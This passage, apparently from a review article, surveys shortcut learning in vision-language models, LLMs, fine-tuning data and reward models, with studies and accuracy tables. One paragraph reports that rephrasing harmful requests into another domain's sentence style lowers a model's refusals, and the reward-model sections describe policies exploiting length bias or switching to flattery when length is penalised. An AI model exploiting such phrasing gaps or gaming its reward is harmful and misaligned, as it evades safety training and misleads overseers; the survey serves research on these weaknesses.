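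PURGE seems to do less damage than fine-tuning on SpuriVerse. On a separate 2,400-question test of spurious cues, it corrected 464 of LLaVA's answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. These counts imply an accuracy of 78.3%, but another table in the paper gives 71.9%. Two tests of hallucination showed similarly few new errors. However, all three tests measure how well a model resists misleading context, so they cannot rule out a loss on ordinary questions like the one seen with SpuriVerse.

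### Subtracting what the context predicts

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, worked on sarcasm and sentiment in posts that combine a picture with text. In their sarcasm dataset, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appear unusually often in sarcastic posts. Their method masks the meaningful parts of the text and the picture, then has the model predict the label from what remains. The simplest version subtracts these predictions from the original one:

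corrected score = p_original − α × p_image context − β × p_text context.

Suppose the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.60, and the image context alone gives it 0.80. With α at 0.5 and no text correction, "sarcastic" scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and "not sarcastic" scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the answer changes to "not sarcastic".

This resembles product of experts, except that the correction comes after training instead of during it. The full version of the method makes corrections both during and after training. It trains separate copies of the model, called experts, to give the wrong label when given only the context of an image or a text. A router selects which experts to use for each post.

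The gains were small. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on sarcasm rose from 86.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 87.7% with subtraction alone and 88.4% with the full method, which took about three times as much computation to train and run. On sentiment, the full method raised accuracy from 69.8% to 72.1%. The router was the weak point, choosing the right correction for 57 of the 569 posts that needed one by the researchers' criteria and leaving 499 uncorrected. An ideal router would have reached 92.4%, but it would need to know the correct labels. Wu and colleagues report average but not worst-group accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts.

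### Choosing a better prompt

SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, changes how the labels are phrased for each picture. It measures the picture's similarity to each label under 80 templates, such as "a photo of a landbird", and uses the template with the largest difference between the highest and lowest similarities. If one template gives similarities of 0.24 and 0.23 and another gives 0.27 and 0.22, SAGE uses the second. The method needs no training and no knowledge of the cue. None of the classifier fixes works this way, because an ordinary classifier has no written labels to rephrase.

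Average worst-group accuracy across five CLIP-type models rose from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. The Waterbirds average is still below the 50% that guessing would give. On that dataset, CLIP with a large ViT improved from 27.6% to 47.8%, CLIP with a ResNet-50 hardly changed, and ALIGN, a similar model, fell from 50.0% to 47.0%.

On Waterbirds, over a third of SAGE's gain comes from abandoning the usual template, since a template picked at random averaged 40.1%. Random templates did not help on CelebA, so the gain there comes from SAGE's selection rule.

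A template can separate the labels widely and still rely on a spurious feature. Ye and colleagues argue that spurious features make the labels hard to tell apart, so a wide separation is a sign of a good template. But if a template leads CLIP to compare only the backgrounds, a waterbird in a forest could match "landbird" far better than "waterbird", and SAGE would score that template highly because the separation is wide, even though the answer is wrong.

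## Do large generative language models still take shortcuts, and do the fixes apply to them?

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is in the input. A language model can also learn a spurious feature of the output, such as the length or bold headings common in good answers. It then takes the shortcut by producing that feature, which may or may not make the answer wrong.

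Groups are harder to define for a generative language model. A request for advice on training for a marathon, for example, has countless acceptable answers and no list of labels to sort them by. DFR also has no small classifier to refit on a few hundred balanced examples, because the model's last layer scores every token in a vocabulary of often more than 100,000 at each step of the answer.

Generative models can also learn spurious correlations from more sources: web text in pre-training, sample answers in fine-tuning, people's judgements of which answer is better, and the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Most researchers test for shortcuts on tasks such as NLI and arithmetic because the answers can be checked.

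### Recent models on language inference

In October 2024, prompted models still made the kind of error that HANS had exposed in BERT. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that Gemini-Pro's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 47.2%, worse than guessing, on pairs built around the constituent heuristic. GPT-4's accuracy fell by between 15% and 35% on pairs with misleading negation, depending on the prompt.

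Later prompted models did much better on HANS itself. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave each model eight solved examples in the prompt. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned two smaller models on a small part of MultiNLI.

| Model | How it learned the task | Date of the study | HANS accuracy |
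|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | eight examples in the prompt | June 2025 | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | eight examples in the prompt | June 2025 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning | September 2026 | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuning | September 2026 | 72.2% |

The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models scored about 92% on MultiNLI, but on HANS they scored below the 77.1% that RoBERTa-Large reached in 2020. They got over 99% of the entailments right but only 39.2% (Llama) and 45.1% (Qwen) of the other pairs, so they still mostly answered "entailment" when the words overlapped. A small training set contains few exceptions to the overlap shortcut, which may be why much larger pre-trained models did no better than RoBERTa. GPT-4o scored higher, but it is also a stronger model, so its score doesn't show that prompting is safer than fine-tuning.

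The newest test dates from November 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed words that a reader would need, such as all the nouns, from NLI pairs. They then measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (accuracy before removal − chance).

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on intact MultiNLI pairs and about 72% without any nouns, for an R of 70. Its R was only 19 on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Every system that answered directly showed this contrast, with an R of 36 to 72 on MultiNLI and 14 to 29 on ANLI.

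Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign that the models had simply memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. Models lost about as much accuracy on pairs whose premise appeared in a public pre-training collection as on pairs whose premise didn't. The researchers also had two other language models write new pairs from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. They kept 168 in the style of MultiNLI and 148 written to avoid the best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models had a higher R on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested had a higher R on the pairs written to avoid the cues.

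This pattern fits a shortcut based on small words such as negations. But the hypotheses written without cues were longer and may have carried more of their meaning in nouns and verbs, which could also explain the pattern.

Even if the explanation is right, the test shows that models have learned the cues but not that the cues cause errors. In the two-cue example, the classifier that recognises the bird 98% of the time follows the bird whenever the cues conflict. If someone painted over the bird, it would use the background, which would then be the best evidence available. On intact pairs written without the known cues, the eight models scored 93% to 98%, at most five points below their scores on the MultiNLI-style pairs. The shortcut seems to decide few answers when the sentences are complete, at least on pairs this easy.

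Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, had nearly the same R on MultiNLI (43) as on ANLI (38). This might mean that reasoning makes a model rely less on the shortcut, but the result comes from 400 pairs per task, and with nouns removed, Grok again did better on the new pairs when the pairs were in MultiNLI's style.

### Cues in the prompt

The examples in a prompt can also contain a spurious correlation. Suppose a prompt for sentiment classification has eight reviews, and the positive ones all say "film" while the negative ones all say "movie". A rule based on that word fits the examples as well as the intended rule does. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists several cues that models pick up this way, including particular words, word overlap, position and writing style. In 2023, Tang and colleagues called language models "lazy learners"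 for relying on such shortcuts, according to *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025).

Honda and Oka tried to counter it by adding explanations to the examples. One version gave a reason for each example's correct label. Their own version gave a reason for every possible label, so that the model had to weigh the alternatives before choosing. These are GPT-4o's scores, with ordinary Quora questions in the last column for comparison with PAWS.

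| Examples in the prompt | HANS | ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 2 | ANLI, round 3 | PAWS | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.1% | 70.7% | 61.1% | 61.6% | 65.2% | 83.7% |
| Reason for the correct label | 86.4% | 75.6% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 82.8% |
| Reasons for every label | 88.9% | 77.4% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 78.9% |

The gains on ANLI are six to seven points, while the change on HANS is small enough to be noise. On PAWS the model gained almost six points but lost about five on ordinary questions. Utama and colleagues' fix for BERT had a similar trade-off. None of these tests uses examples with a deliberately planted correlation, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts learned from a prompt.

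A cue can also be part of the question. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that says a famous professor favours option C, which leads models to choose C whether or not it is correct and then write a justification for it. In the paper's own experiments on modular arithmetic, models skipped more reasoning steps when one number in the problem had a value that correlated with the solution.

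*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcuts in a way that suits written reasoning. A chain of reasoning is a shortcut if its answer passes when the hint is present but fails when the hint is removed. This test is similar to swapping the background behind a bird, and it doesn't require dividing the data into groups. But it also labels cases as shortcuts when the problem was too hard for the model and trusting the hint was sensible.

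### Sentence structure as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less obvious cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. If geography questions tend to share one pattern and food questions another, a model could recognise the topic from the pattern alone. In their example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

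To control the correlation, they built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral, stating only that two things have some association, so that no verb would reveal the subject. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on these examples and tested them on each fact in its usual pattern and in a pattern from another domain:

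| Wording of the test sentence | 1B, usual / other pattern | 7B, usual / other pattern | 13B, usual / other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

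Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a familiar fact appeared in another domain's sentence pattern, with the wording used in training, and larger models did no better. In the usual pattern, replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two things.

With random words in the right pattern, accuracy was at most 24%, so the table doesn't support the strongest reading, that structure alone produces the answer. The fall in the other rows is also hard to call an error, because the wording was neutral and the pattern was often the only sign of which fact the sentence was about. For example, a sentence saying only that a person is associated with something could be about their birthplace, occupation or native language. The experiment shows that models readily learn a link between structure and domain, but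 in this data the link was partly the right thing to learn.

Shaib and colleagues then tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates. On sentiment, when the templates changed from "in-domain" to "cross-domain", accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B, from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy stayed at 33%.

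These drops are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. The researchers couldn't see which templates a model had learned, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it and as cross-domain otherwise. A model that is merely sensitive to phrasing would probably also do worse on close variants of the templates it had failed on. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on structure should do well in-domain even when the words make no sense, but OLMo-2-7B scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. The researchers also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2.

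The same link can affect safety training. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests mainly in the sentence patterns that its training data pair with refusals, it may comply with a request in another style. In a test on 1,000 harmful requests, OLMo-2-7B's refusals depended partly on phrasing unrelated to harm. Adding phrasing from a domain without refusals made the model refuse less often in most variations, while phrasing from another domain sometimes made it refuse more.

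### Cues in the answers used for fine-tuning

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a language model on good answers or on comparisons between answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in this kind of data. They trained 162 versions of Llama 3, one for each combination of three model sizes (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), nine datasets, three training methods and two levels of contamination (the cue in 10% or 90% of the training data).

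The methods differ in what they learn from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce the good answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% contamination.

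| Task | What good answers had in common | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a common word such as "the" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic | a result between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document | a common word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a document | a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
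| Questions about a document | information from late in the document | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document | the reply "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The remaining datasets tested whether models follow instructions about wording, and on two of those three most versions scored close to zero.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods, DPO and KTO, are relatively robust in arithmetic and that SFT is stronger on documents. The absolute scores support this, except for the "no answer" data. On documents, however, SFT started higher but lost 12 points with one cue and 36 with another, while DPO never lost more than three. DPO may have been more stable because it changed the models less. It ran for one pass through the data, compared with three for SFT, at about a seventh of the learning rate. Scores for the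 original models would help settle this, but the results tables don't include them.

More contamination often did no harm, and SFT even gained ten points on arithmetic when nearly all the training answers lay between 1 and 5. This is probably because many of these cues are features of the output, and a model that learns to put "the" or a date into its answers can still answer correctly. The cues that did the most damage changed what the model answered or which part of the input it used. The "no answer" data are closer to an extreme class imbalance than to a shortcut, since they train the model to give one reply to everything.

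Shuieh and colleagues also measured accuracy over all the test questions, but not separately for those where the cue is misleading. They could therefore have missed a drop limited to a small group of questions.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, can also teach the model to rely on a spurious cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. During training, factual questions came with a meaningless tag that suggested a web index. The agent later made unnecessary searches on mathematics problems with the same tag. The measure of extra searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another.

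The reverse experiment had little effect. Mathematics problems in training carried tags that suggested code, with the same group imbalance, but the use of Python changed by less than a point on one set of factual questions and by at most 3.8 points on another. As with BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, equally strong correlations in the data did not lead to equal reliance on them.

### Shortcuts in the models that score answers

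Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single score. It learns from pairs in which people, or other models, have chosen the better answer. The usual formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. The difference r_A − r_B is the log-odds that A is better, so the arithmetic of the two-cue example applies directly. Suppose that people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Length then has a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the reward model can judge quality correctly 90% of the time, quality has a weight of 2.20 and length rarely matters. On questions where its judgement is right only 55% of the time, quality has a weight of 0.20, and the longer answer wins.

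A shortcut does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because the language model learns to write whatever scores well. It can write longer answers than any in the training pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which this training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search stage of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of such pairs for testing reward models. In the safety part, apologetic refusals appeared only in preferred answers and had an odds ratio of 161. Headings were the main cue in the part on factual accuracy, and most cues in the part on staying on topic were the length and formatting of the rejected answer. Length also predicted the preference in a part designed to be neutral, with an odds ratio of 2.0.

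These are correlations in test data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model, so their results show only that a reward model could score well by taking shortcuts. Some of the cues may also be relevant. Refusing is usually the right response to a harmful request, so a refusal is relevant to the label, much as "superb" is in a film review, and only the apology is superfluous.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. To test for length bias, they wrote correct answers to school mathematics problems in two versions, averaging 171 and 477 words, along with a wrong answer of 184 words. A good reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had tried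 to remove the preference for length, instead penalised long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to those stated with some doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

The test of flattery is the closest to a worst-group test. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a user's suggestion. These figures show how often the reward model sided with the user:

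| Reward model | User is wrong (ideal: 0%) | User is right (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 100% |

Only the suggestion changed, and each model could answer the question without it, so this is good evidence that the suggestion caused the errors. Style also matters. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

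### Correcting reward models

The fix that Fein and colleagues propose is a relative of DFR. They take the vector that the reward model computes just before its last layer, and average it over long answers and over short ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p for length. They then remove that direction from the vector h of every new answer:

h′ = h − (p·h) p.

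If the last layer is linear with weights w, the new score is w·h′ = (w − (w·p) p)·h. Removing the direction is therefore the same as changing only the last layer's weights. DFR finds its new weights by fitting balanced data, whereas this method calculates them from one known cue.

The correction worked well for length. In DeBERTa, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% after). Removing the bias did little to help the models pick the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

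The method also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, and for three models it reduced the effect of an answer's position. It failed on flattery, where Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without losing either agreement with users who were right or some other useful behaviour. They conclude that the direction for agreement also carries useful information. Joshi and colleagues got a similar result when they removed word overlap from an NLI model.

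Other researchers have adapted classifier fixes more directly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes several of them:

- Product of experts, which a 2023 study used to separate what people want from the length of the response.
- Preference data balanced for length, the counterpart of balancing groups.
- ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length and discards the second.
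- Crome, which adds edited answers that differ either in quality or only in style, much like counterfactual data for NLI.

*Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges that these methods work on the biases they target, but argues that generally handling one bias at a time is a serious weakness, because length, flattery and confident language are correlated. If training stops rewarding length, the language model can turn to flattery or confident language instead. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which length balancing and the two-output design both lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people prefer the longer answer. Length is a poor guide to quality, but some good answers need to be long, so a reward model that ignores length will also make mistakes.

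*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats word overlap, the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question, as a possible bias and cites HANS as the precedent. It treats length, exclamation marks and bold text as possible biases too.

### Telling the model which rule to learn

Language models can also use a fix that image classifiers lack, a written description of the intended rule. Gao and colleagues add such descriptions to the training loss:

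L = L₀ + λ (L₊ − γ L₋).

L₀ is the ordinary loss. L₊ is the loss when the prompt begins with good advice, such as to judge a comment by its meaning in context. L₋ is the loss when the prompt begins with bad advice, such as to judge a comment by the identities it mentions. Subtracting L₋ trains the model not to reach the correct answer by using the bad rule. λ and γ control the strength of the two added terms. The model gets no advice at test time.

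In one artificial task, every training example has the form (y − 2, y + 2) → y, such as (3, 7) → 5, so adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 2 from the second both fit perfectly. With no minority examples, Group DRO, DFR and Just Train Twice would have nothing to give extra weight to. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first number in 65% of test cases and the second in 35%. When the loss included advice favouring the first number, the model followed that number 96% of the time, and when the advice favoured the second, it followed the second 100% of the time.

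The gains on realistic data were smaller:

| Test | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With advice in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, pairs that are not entailments | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 47.5% |
| HANS, pairs that are not entailments | Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| Diagnosis with a misleading suggestion | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 45.2% |
| Toxic comments linked to gender (F1, averaged over both labels) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.761 | 0.864 |
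| Toxic comments linked to gender (F1, averaged over both labels) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.707 | 0.817 |

Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same. In the diagnosis task, 70% of the suggestions in the training cases matched the correct diagnosis. The model still did 23 points worse with a misleading suggestion than without one, so the advice weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. Simply placing the good advice in the training prompts was less reliable, since it helped almost as much on diagnosis (43.7%) but lowered both models' toxicity scores.

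### Fixes that remain largely untested

It is hard to find tests of Group DRO, Just Train Twice or DFR against a known shortcut in a model that writes free text. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues in reward-model data but ran their fixes only on BERT and RoBERTa. Shuieh and colleagues compared training methods without correcting for the planted cues. Korakakis and colleagues applied interpolated learning to generative models, but only to classify sentence pairs.

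The missing fixes would be easiest to try on reward models. These models have one output and a small last layer, and a program can group preference pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer. The model that writes the answers has none of these advantages, so for now most corrections reach it indirectly, through its training data or the reward model that scores it.
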